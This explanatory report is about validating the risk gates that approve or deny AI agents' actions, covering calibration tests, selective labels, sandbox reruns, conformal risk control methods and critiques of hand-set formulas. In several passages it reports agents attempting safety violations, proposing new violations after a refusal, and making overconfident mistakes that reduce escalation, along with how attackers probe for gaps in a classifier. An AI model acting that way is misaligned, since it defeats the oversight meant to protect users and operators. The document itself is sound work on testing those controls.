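Supervisors also have rules of thumb for models in general. The best known was the US guidance SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it on April 17, 2026.

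The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. Reviewers examine whether the design, assumptions and data make sense, compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring the model as conditions change. Banks should normally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank can't wait, it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use. The guidance also keeps SR 11-7's idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

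Two passages apply directly to hand-set numbers. According to the first, when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its outputs with outcomes helps show how good that judgement was. According to the second, banks should validate what they buy from vendors, including parameter values, even when the vendor keeps its code secret. A bank that bought ARF would have to ask where the 10 and the 8 in ARF's loss formulas came from.

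But the guidance may not cover such a gate. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, though it covers other AI models. It also defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" and leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. SR 11-7 had expressly included quantitative methods whose inputs came partly or wholly from expert judgement. A points-based gate like the one in *Agent Control Protocol* would probably fall outside the new definition because its formula is simple, even if all its inputs are hand-set. A gate that fits a logistic regression would probably fall inside it, unless examiners consider the gate part of the agent.

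In November 2026 the OCC addressed part of the gap with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and, following a recent executive order, calls AI "Super Intelligence". It suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure, its authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also says monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

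Neither document is binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the April guidance, and Morrison Foerster reads the November framework as creating no new requirements for banks. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. If a gate's prior is untested, they may act only after the loss has occurred.

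## Testing whether a gate's probabilities are calibrated

A bank's backtest checks one stated probability, such as 1%, against a year of outcomes. A gate can assign a different probability to every request, so its operator has to group similar probabilities before comparing them with what happened.

### Calibrated but useless

Operators usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort past requests into bins by the probability of harm the gate assigned, then plot the share of each bin that turned out harmful against the bin's average probability. If the gate is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of requests in it.

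A gate can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. For example, if 200 of 10,000 table deletions are harmful, Anthropic's classifier, with the error rates from the original example, passes 9,795 deletions, including 34 harmful ones, and blocks 205, including 166 harmful ones. Three gates assign probabilities to these requests. The first doesn't use the classifier and gives every request the base rate of 2%. The second uses the classifier with the correct prior of 2%, and the third uses it with a prior of 10%.

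| Gate | Probability if passed | Probability if blocked | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.01960 |
| Classifier, 2% prior | 0.35% | 81% | 0 | 0.00656 |
| Classifier, 10% prior | 1.9% | 96% | 1.8 points | 0.00724 |

The first gate is perfectly calibrated, since 2% of the requests it rates at 2% are harmful, but it can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. ECE ranks it level with the second gate and ahead of the third. The Brier score ranks it last, because that score has three parts:

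Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty is h(1 − h), where h is the overall share of harmful requests. It is 0.0196 for all three gates. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the assigned probability and the observed rate. It is 0.00068 for the third gate and zero for the others. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's harm rate and h, so it measures how well the gate separates the cases. It is zero for the first gate and 0.01304 for the other two.

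Wide bins can also hide errors. With ten bins of equal width, every probability below 10% falls into the same bin. Suppose two kinds of request are equally common, with true harm rates of 0.1% and 3.9%, and a gate assigns each kind the other's rate. The bin's average probability and its harm rate are both 2%, so the gate appears perfectly calibrated. An operator whose threshold is 1% needs several narrow bins around 1%.

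### Errors near the threshold

Suppose a false approval costs $5,000 and a false denial $50, so that a gate without a reviewer should deny any request with a risk above 0.99%. The third gate overstates the risk of requests the classifier blocked by 15 percentage points, but it should deny those requests anyway. It overstates the risk of requests the classifier passed by only 1.5 points, but this raises its estimate from 0.35% to 1.9%, above the threshold. The gate therefore denies all 9,761 harmless requests that the classifier passed, at a cost of $488,000. Approving everything the classifier passed would have cost $170,000.

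The first gate also denies everything, so the two gates make identical decisions despite very different Brier scores. A gate can therefore have a good Brier score and still make bad decisions at a particular threshold.

Shaikh proves a limit on how much expected loss inaccurate probabilities can add for the small model that can hand over to a stronger one. If the threshold is set where both choices have the same expected loss, the added loss is at most the loss from one error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. A large ECE proves that this gap is large, because ECE can't exceed it. But the gap can also be large when ECE is small.

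The limit does not hold at other thresholds. In Shaikh's counterexample, the correct threshold is 75%, but the designer has set it at 50%. If a model estimates its chance of success at 51% when it is really 49%, the loss is 0.26 of the cost of an error, even though the estimate is off by only 0.02. Nearly all of that loss comes from the hand-set threshold.

Shaikh also simulated confident mistakes by making up to 30% of the tasks the small model would fail look like successes. Accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. An operator who watched only the escalation rate would have thought the model was doing better.

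### How many clean trials a low rate needs

When harms are rare, there are few harmful outcomes to plot. If a gate correctly assigns a 1% probability of harm to each of 200 requests, two will be harmful on average, but four or more will be harmful about one time in seven by chance.

When there are no failures, the data can only set an upper limit on the failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

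Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. The gate that controls a potentially fatal action has a threshold of 3.5 in a million, which would take about 850,000 trials without a failure to support.

A medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, which applies equally to gates. If the operator notices only half of all broken services, 30,000 apparently clean deletions support an upper limit of 2 harmful deletions in 10,000 rather than 1.

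Software engineers faced this problem with aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If a system just met that limit, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system.

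Butler and Finelli also examine the practice of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, removing the first six bugs in turn cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Likewise, a team that patches its gate after every incident can't rely on extrapolation to reach a very low failure rate.

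Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely and run quickly. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to run needs only 16 days of testing. An operator might run 30,000 table deletions in a sandbox within days. But the test requests have to resemble the real ones, and somebody still has to determine whether each deletion did harm, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than the run itself.

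Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly found, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the reliability society demands of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing gives a bound, but not one low enough for avionics. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to permit operation are "so often wrong".

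### Outcomes that nobody observes

All these calculations need outcomes, and a denied request has none. Suppose the gate approves what the classifier passes and denies the rest. Its log contains 9,795 approved deletions, of which 34 (0.35%) did harm. The true share of harmful requests among all requests is 2%. From the log alone, the operator can tell only that the true share is between 0.34%, if none of the 205 denied requests would have done harm, and 2.39%, if all would have.

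Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to data that come from the same decision system the evaluators want to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Similarly, researchers who tested lending algorithms on approved applicants got a misleading picture of how well the algorithms worked for all applicants.

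*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated, which could affect whether a system meets the EU AI Act's requirement of "appropriate levels of accuracy". The paper addresses this by considering every possible set of values for the missing outcomes, as in the range from 0.34% to 2.39%.

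A gate that learns from its own log can preserve its mistakes. In the worst case described in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), the gate gives an action a bad score, never runs it, and so never corrects the score.

Outcome logs also omit attempted violations that other safeguards stopped. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% but completed them at a rate of only 41%. An operator who counted only completed violations would underestimate by half the rate of violations that could occur if those safeguards failed.

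### Audits, shadow operation and reruns

In a random audit, an investigator samples denied requests at random and works out whether each would have done harm. Where the damage is easy to undo, the operator can let a few of them run instead. If the operator audits 20 of the 205 denied deletions and finds 16 harmful, the 95% interval for the harmful share of all 205 is 56% to 94%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that denial was right at any threshold near 1%. Every kind of denied request must have some chance of selection. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* points out that adding randomness only among the actions a gate already allows doesn't help with those below the cut-off.

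In shadow operation, the gate records its decisions but doesn't enforce them. The operator observes every outcome, including the harmful ones, so this method suits a new gate that runs behind an existing safeguard. However, shadow operation can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose actions get equally accurate risk scores. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No analysis of ungated runs and their scores can distinguish the two systems.

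Reruns in a sandbox can fill that gap. Zhao and colleagues studied two gates that refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. They had 7,200 logged episodes from an agent without such a gate, along with saved copies of the sandbox from just before each high-scoring step. They restarted the agent from those copies, with the refusal added, and compared the predicted share of harmful episodes with live runs:

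| Gate | From logs alone | With reruns | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4–34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 10.0–45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The evaluators had declared in advance that they would approve a gate only if harm was at most 25% and enough tasks succeeded. The logs weren't enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, they approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, and the live results would have led them to the same decisions. The reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test.

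The restored state has to be accurate. When a second agent took over work from a first, 11.5% of live episodes were harmful. Reruns from the actual handover point predicted just under 12%, but reruns from a clean workspace predicted 17.8%. A sandbox also needs to contain whatever the harm would affect. Deleting a table looks harmless if the sandbox lacks the live service that reads it.

### Drift and people who adapt

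A calibrated gate may become miscalibrated over time as the share of harmful requests changes. If the share of harmful deletions rises from 2% to 6% and the classifier stays equally accurate, the probability that a passed request is harmful rises from 0.35% to 1.08%. With a threshold of 0.99%, the gate should now deny these requests, but it will keep approving them until somebody updates the prior. Continued audits would reveal the change, since about 11 of every 1,000 passed requests would be harmful instead of three or four.

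A model update can make old logs nearly useless. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them, although the old model had reproduced them all. Even announcing the gate in the agent's prompt made the agent abandon tasks more often than expected from the logs.

Attackers change their behaviour deliberately. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and an attacker can make ten independent attempts, at least one gets through 84% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. The 17% came from agents that had overstepped by mistake, so it may be far too low for an attacker searching for actions the classifier misses. Limiting repeated attempts helps, and so does testing the gate with hired attackers who know how it works.

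### Setting a threshold without a prior

Conformal risk control, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), sets a gate's threshold directly from labelled cases. The designer collects n past actions with known harm labels and a risk score for each, and chooses a tolerated rate of harm. The gate then uses the highest threshold at which

(harmful actions that the gate would approve + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerated rate

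With 999 labelled actions and a tolerated rate of 1%, the gate may approve at most nine harmful ones. Assuming the worst, that the next request is also harmful and gets through, the total is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If that request could equally well have been any of the 1,000, its expected loss is no more than the average over all of them, which is at most 1%.

The method needs no prior, and the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. Poor scores make the gate block more harmless actions but don't invalidate the bound. The method does require exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as the calibration cases and the new case having the same joint distribution in any order. This holds for independent requests from an unchanging source, but not when the source drifts or attackers adapt.

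For a tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, the conformal method needs at least 9,999 labelled actions, while the rule of three needs 30,000. The conformal method needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the conformal bound holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so the threshold from one particular set may produce a failure rate above the tolerated one. The rule of three gives 95% confidence about one fixed failure rate.

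Designers also can't count on the gate's expected loss being well below the tolerated rate. Under mild conditions, it is within 2/(n + 1) of that rate, according to *ReCIRC* (2026). If only 2% of requests are harmful and the tolerated rate is 5%, the rule may approve everything.

The tolerated rate is therefore a hand-set parameter that replaces the loss ratio. A single rate for all actions can hide the worst actions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside content may reasonably influence the text of an email but should never determine its recipient. The paper sets a separate limit for each kind of field, because a rare failure in the recipient field disappears in an average over many harmless fields.

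People also choose the harm labels, and those labels can be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-checking system in which a software bug labelled clauses as compliant even where a reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent then lost marks for correct answers. Labels can also be circular. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a gate for a simulated distillation plant intercepted 100% of unsafe proposals, but the labels came from the same safety margins the gate used to block proposals. The paper states this and does not count the 100% as a success.

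### CORA

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores each proposed action, and the gate executes the action if the score is below the conformal threshold. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends that the agent abort, reconsider or ask the user.

According to the paper, a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions on average. The formula guarantees less, because it divides the number of harmful actions executed by all proposed actions, including those the gate rejects. If the gate executed one proposal in ten, a 1% budget would allow 10% of the executed actions to be harmful.

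In a test on 1,075 actions with a 5% budget, the method set a threshold of 0.952. The gate executed 90% of the actions, and 2.42% of all actions were both harmful and executed. If the scores were calibrated, this threshold would mean that a false denial is 20 times as bad as a false approval. The scores probably aren't calibrated, because the Guardian's training gave extra weight to harmful examples.

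In another experiment in the paper, with the same threshold, budget and number of actions, harm was 5.67%, which is over the budget. The share of executed actions was also higher, at 93%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but these figures may include actions that the Diagnostician let through after the Guardian rejected them, which the conformal bound wouldn't cover.

The comparison with other agents is mixed. On 150 harmful tasks written for the study, CORA had a higher harm rate (4.37%) than AutoGLM, a phone agent without a gate (3.58%). Feng and colleagues emphasise that CORA's "goal achievement" was 80% and AutoGLM's 44%, but they define goal achievement as the share of steps executed, whether or not the task succeeds. The printed rates also don't all fit the definitions. GPT-5's harm rate is given as 0.34% of executed steps and 0.40% of all steps, but the first figure can't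 be lower than the second.

On MobileRisk, an outside benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases, more than any other system tested, but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. It completed eight of 20 ordinary phone tasks, compared with six for AutoGLM alone.

The 150 harmful tasks don't test the conformal guarantee, because people wrote them independently of the calibration data, so the two sets aren't exchangeable. The harm labels also lean toward leniency, because for two of the three types of harm, the prompt instructs the language model judging each step to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient.

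### G-CARB

Labelling each step separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might read a private certificate, copy a field into a note and later email the note to an outsider. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the budget to whole episodes. A ledger records whether any of five kinds of harm, including leaks and financial actions, has happened. The gate hands over to a human or a sandbox when a step's score is above the threshold. Steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way, because only the episodes need to be exchangeable.

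They tested the method on 984 recorded episodes from each of two small language models. They randomly split the episodes into calibration and test halves 200 times. With a 5% budget, the average results were:

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful episodes, no gate | 13.3% | 22.5% |
| Harmful episodes, budget applied per step | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Harmful episodes, budget applied per episode | 3.5% | 4.1% |
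| Episodes stopped, budget applied per episode | 52% | 99% |

The per-step gate, a simplified version of CORA, stayed within its budget. For Qwen2.5, the reported harm rate was 2.7% of steps, but as many episodes were harmful as with no gate. An episode with one harmful step among many harmless ones has a low per-step harm rate, however serious the harm.

The per-episode gate kept average harm below 5%, but for Qwen3 it did so by stopping almost every episode. Stopping 78% of episodes at random before they began, and letting the rest run without the gate, would also have kept expected harm at 5%. The conformal bound is valid in both cases, so meeting it is no evidence that the risk score is any good.

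Yu and colleagues set the score's weights by hand, for example 0.52 for a visible path from private data to an outgoing action. G-CARB's contribution is to score only the earlier records connected to the proposed action. For Qwen2.5, this raised the share of tasks completed without a handover by about ten percentage points compared with scoring the whole history, but choosing the same number of earlier records at random worked about as well. The connections mattered in artificial tests built around them, where G-CARB stopped every leak without stopping any harmless episodes.

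The ledger is hand-made too, and nobody has independently checked it for errors. It can miss a leak if the agent paraphrases the private text.

### When new requests differ from the calibration set

Another of G-CARB's artificial tests shows that a calibrated gate can fail when exchangeability does not hold. Half of the episodes contained a leak, and the calibrated gate stopped every leak. When Yu and colleagues kept the threshold fixed but removed the two kinds of evidence that connected the private data to the outgoing message, all the leaks got through.

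Recalibrating restores the bound, but it can make the gate stop more episodes. In a different artificial test, 20% of the recorded connections between steps were deleted and the gate was recalibrated. Average harm stayed within the budget because the gate now stopped every episode.

Several methods are designed to keep a guarantee under milder changes. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to non-exchangeable data. Opoku (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, adds an allowance for drift and calibrates on an agent's whole run, because a final answer can look acceptable after a failed search or a wrong tool result. Feng and colleagues give more weight to calibration cases from the apps people use most after deployment, but they don't claim this fully restores the guarantee. Rahman and colleagues tested their separate limits against gradual drift and adaptive attackers.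 These limits held more consistently than those of the other methods tested, but the formal guarantee still requires exchangeable data or a fresh calibration.

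## Checks that separate a working formula from a decorative one

A new gate cannot be tested for calibration because it has no outcomes yet, but someone deciding whether to buy or approve it can still learn a lot from its documentation. A formula is decorative if the decisions would be the same without it, or if one or two unjustified numbers determine its result.

### Six checks

| Check | Passes if | Fails if |
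|---|---|---|
| Trace every number to its origin | Each number leads back to a record, a documented elicitation or a named person who chose it | A number has no history before its appearance in the formula |
| Recompute the published examples | The printed inputs give the printed results | The results need other constants, or the inputs break the formula's own definitions |
| Check units and signs | Terms that are added share a unit, and each term moves the decision in the intended direction | The formula adds dollars to a probability, or more uncertainty makes approval easier |
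| Replace the formula with a plain threshold | Some decisions change, and outcomes favour the formula in those cases | Almost no decisions change, or nobody has counted |
| See whether the conclusion restates an input | Several inputs could have changed the conclusion | One assumption fixes the conclusion whatever the other inputs are |
| Name the outcome that would force a revision | The operator writes it down before deployment, with a number | Every possible outcome fits the formula |

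Most of these checks need only a calculator. ARF fails the first three because its constants have no recorded source, its sample output doesn't follow from them, and it penalizes escalation more as uncertainty rises.

Comparing the formula with a plain threshold takes a few thousand logged requests. The operator sorts them by a single input, such as a classifier's score, and sets the threshold so that it denies as many requests as the formula does. Otherwise the test only compares a strict gate with a lenient one. The operator then counts and investigates the requests on which the two disagree. A formula that changes 12 decisions in 10,000 may still be worth having if those 12 are deletions of production data that the threshold would have approved. Derner's comparison of CATWAY with simpler gates is a good example of this check.

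The last check is to decide in advance how many harmful outcomes would require a new prior. For example, if the classifier has passed 1,000 table deletions and the gate puts each one's chance of harm at 0.35%, the operator could commit to setting a new prior if nine or more turn out to be harmful. If the 0.35% is right, that will happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If the true rate has risen to 1.08%, as in the earlier example of drift, the operator has about a 75% chance of detecting the rise. Basel's backtest also fixes its limits in advance.

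### A failure probability of 98%

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for the expected loss from an automated decision:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the system runs at automation level A, a rating from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The derivation is correct, and separating the first two factors makes sense because a company can either prevent failures or stop them from doing damage.

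They illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software on August 1, 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They write

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

and infer that P(F) was about 0.98 "per deployment event".

Only one of these inputs can be traced to a source. The $440 million is the loss that Knight announced on August 2, although Srivastava and Sah cite the US securities regulator's order against the firm, which puts the loss at over $460 million. The $500 million is an unsourced "estimated maximum exposure", but the formula calls for an average, not a maximum. Knight's actual loss is the only one on record, and entering it as the average gives a failure probability of 111%.

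A bigger problem is that the left side should be an expected loss, which averages over every deployment, including those in which nothing went wrong. Srivastava and Sah instead enter the loss from a single disaster. If Knight had installed new software 1,000 times and lost $440 million once, the average would be $440,000 per deployment, and the same equation would put P(F) at about 0.1%. Knight could hardly have survived many deployments at a 98% failure rate, since this one failure used up nearly all of its capital. Srivastava and Sah do list the number of deployments among the data that a proper validation would need.

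The 0.9 fails the check on units because it is Knight's automation level, while the formula needs the probability that a failure at that level leads to harm. In a second example, the same automation level gives a probability of 0.85. The relation between the two quantities is one of the questions Srivastava and Sah leave open.

The 0.9 doesn't follow from their definition of automation either. They define the level as the highest of three ratings, one of which is 1 when the system decides by itself and 0.5 when a human approves its decisions. They describe Knight's order execution as fully autonomous, so its level should be 1. An arrangement that relies on human approval should have a level of at least 0.5, yet they assign 0.3 and 0.1 to two such arrangements.

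### Two reductions of about 83%

Srivastava and Sah next estimate how much money Knight would have saved with better oversight. They assume that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have lowered the probability of harm after a failure from 0.9 to 0.15. The expected loss then falls to $74 million, 83% less than the real loss.

Their second example is a lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures lead to harm, and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% do, and the monthly loss falls by 82.4% to $225,000.

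The arithmetic in the lending example is right, but the failure rate and the cost per failure appear in both the "before" and the "after" figure, so they cancel:

- Knight Capital: 1 − 0.15 / 0.9 = 83.3%
- lender: 1 − 0.15 / 0.85 = 82.4%

The reduction would still be 82.4% if the lender's failure rate were 30% instead of 3%, or if each failure cost $5. The close agreement between the results for the Knight trading disaster and the lender isn't evidence either, because both use the same 0.15. Srivastava and Sah defend that figure for Knight only as consistent with the direction in which automation should matter, but any probability below 0.9 would also be consistent with it.

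They call the lending example "intentionally stylised" and leave empirical validation to future work, which is fair for an illustration. But their conclusion treats the Knight example as a result. They write that modest reductions in automation "could have reduced expected losses by over 80%" and that Knight should have moved money from model accuracy to deployment controls. Their numbers don't support the second claim. In another scenario, better testing cuts P(F) from 0.98 to 0.1 and the loss by 90%, more than oversight does. Without knowing what each option costs, nobody can tell which was the better investment.

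One of their theorems also restates its assumptions. They assume that harm requires execution and that executing a failed output always does harm, then conclude that the probability of harm after a failure equals the probability that the failed output is executed. The result is still convenient because an operator can count executions, but if only half of the executed failures do harm, the theorem gives twice the right probability. Although the paper's subtitle describes a Bayesian framework, they don't update a prior on evidence in either example.

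Srivastava and Sah suggest that organisations require more oversight for any system whose probability of harm after a failure exceeds a threshold that each organisation sets for itself. The failure rate and the size of the loss could affect this decision only through the choice of threshold. In both examples, the rule "add a human check wherever one failure can cost $50,000" would lead to the same advice as the full formula, so the formula has not yet changed any decisions.

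They come closest to passing the last check. They predict that more automation goes with more harm, and they describe a study of over 500 incidents, which would have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference. They don't name a result that would make them revise anything, but they could. Their examples assume differences of about sixfold. A threefold difference is a 67% reduction, so any smaller difference should make them withdraw their claim of "over 80%".

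The case for oversight doesn't depend on these numbers. Knight lost about $9.8 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, a switch that stopped trading after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. This estimate uses the recorded loss, the recorded time and one assumption that anyone with the trading records could check. It also correctly treats the switch as reducing the size of the loss rather than its probability, because the switch acts only after five minutes of losses.

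In the lending example, review costs $100,000 a month and pays for itself if it raises the share of failures stopped from 15% to 22%. This weaker claim is easier to defend than one that relies on the 85% figure, but the lender still has to test its reviewers, since Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### Unexplained constants in a security standard

Companies around the world use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate security flaws in software, even though its equation contains unexplained numbers. Version 3 converts eight ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10. A flaw that attackers can exploit over the internet gets 0.85 for one of those ratings, and a flaw that requires physical access gets 0.2. For some flaws, the equation raises a term to the 15th power. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring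 System Base Score Equation*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that the specification explains neither the constants nor the exponent.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, had made the same complaint for years. Its *Current state of practice* says that the standard's maintainers have not justified the formula "either formally or empirically", that a high score doesn't predict which flaws attackers will exploit, and that analysts interpret the ratings inconsistently. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that CERT/CC's researchers also objected that too many organisations use the score to measure their own risk.

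To set the constants, the maintainers sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the sorting. The fit wasn't exact, so the maintainers announced an "acceptable deviation" of half a point. They didn't publish the data, so nobody else could repeat the exercise.

Mell and colleagues, who included one of the Carnegie Mellon critics, therefore tested the equation against expert judgment. They took the 66 combinations of ratings that cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database and had 12 of the standard's own experts compare them in pairs. They merged the answers into one ranking, then calculated how much the scores would have to change to agree with it. The average change was 0.13 points and the maximum was 0.40. Only one of the 66 was in the wrong severity band.

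This is a good but limited result for the formula. The experts were maintainers of the standard, so the test shows that the equation reproduces their opinions, but not that those opinions predict damage. Because the calculation started from the equation's own scores and moved them as little as possible, it mainly tested their order. It could hardly reveal whether the gap between, say, a 6 and a 9 is the right size. Mell and colleagues agree with the critics that such mathematics is invalid in most cases, but consider it acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws.

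The restriction matters when someone multiplies a score by a probability. Suppose one flaw has a severity of 9 and a 4% chance of exploitation, and another has a severity of 5 and an 8% chance. The products are 0.36 and 0.40, so the second flaw looks more urgent. But if exploitation would cost $1 million for the first flaw and $50,000 for the second, the expected losses are $40,000 and $4,000. Multiplying by probability therefore ranked the flaws in the wrong order of expected loss, even though the scores ranked their severity correctly.

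The current version has a clearer origin. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, which maintains the standard, the developers grouped about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 sets and had experts compare the sets. The scores now come from a lookup table. They are still opinions about severity, but the procedure behind them is documented. CERT/CC built an alternative that uses decision tables to get from ratings in words to an action without any arithmetic. The first design goal in CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* is to define whose decision it is.

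### A score fitted to outcomes

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes it as a machine-learning model with about 1,400 signals that are updated daily. The first version was a spreadsheet formula with 16 variables, according to *Introducing EPSS v4*, a post by Empirical Security, the company that produces the scores.

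EPSS version 5 came out on June 15, 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports how well each version ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Version 4 scored 0.514, and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data. These are the developers' own figures, but the equation does not define the outcomes used to score it, so a bad model would have scored badly.

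The developers also compare EPSS with a plain threshold. Many organisations repair every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher, which is more than half of all published flaws, or over 159,000. According to the post on version 4, attackers exploited about 12,000 flaws in a month. Even if all of those scored 7 or higher, fewer than 8% of the repairs would fix a flaw exploited that month.

EPSS gives a gate a probability but no losses, and it estimates whether anyone will exploit the flaw anywhere, not whether a particular hospital will be harmed. A good ranking score also doesn't prove that flaws given a 10% probability are exploited about 10% of the time. Empirical Security says it refined the calibration in version 5, which matters for customers who multiply the probabilities by losses, but the announcement includes no calibration results.

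### Dawes's case for crude weights

The best argument for hand-set numbers comes from psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared four ways of combining the same information about a person into a prediction. Experts used their judgement. One formula weighted every factor equally, another used random weights, and a third used weights fitted to data. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, with the fitted weights tested on new cases:

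| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

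Equal weights did better than the judges every time and better than the fitted weights in three of the four rows. Even random weights did better than the judges. The fitted weights were clearly better only for the psychiatric patients, with 78 patients per factor. The Illinois data had nine students per factor, and Dawes estimates that fitting becomes worthwhile at about 15 to 20 people per factor.

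Crude weights work because different weightings of the same factors give similar results. If two factors are uncorrelated, doubling the weight of one gives predictions that correlate at 0.80 with those from doubling the weight of the other. Experts are useful for knowing which factors matter and in which direction, but people are bad at combining those factors consistently.

A gate that adds up hand-set points, like the one in *Agent Control Protocol*, resembles Dawes's formulas and may well do better than a tired reviewer who approves everything. But Dawes put all the factors on a common scale before adding them, and even his random weights had the right signs. His result therefore doesn't support a gate that fails the check on units and signs.

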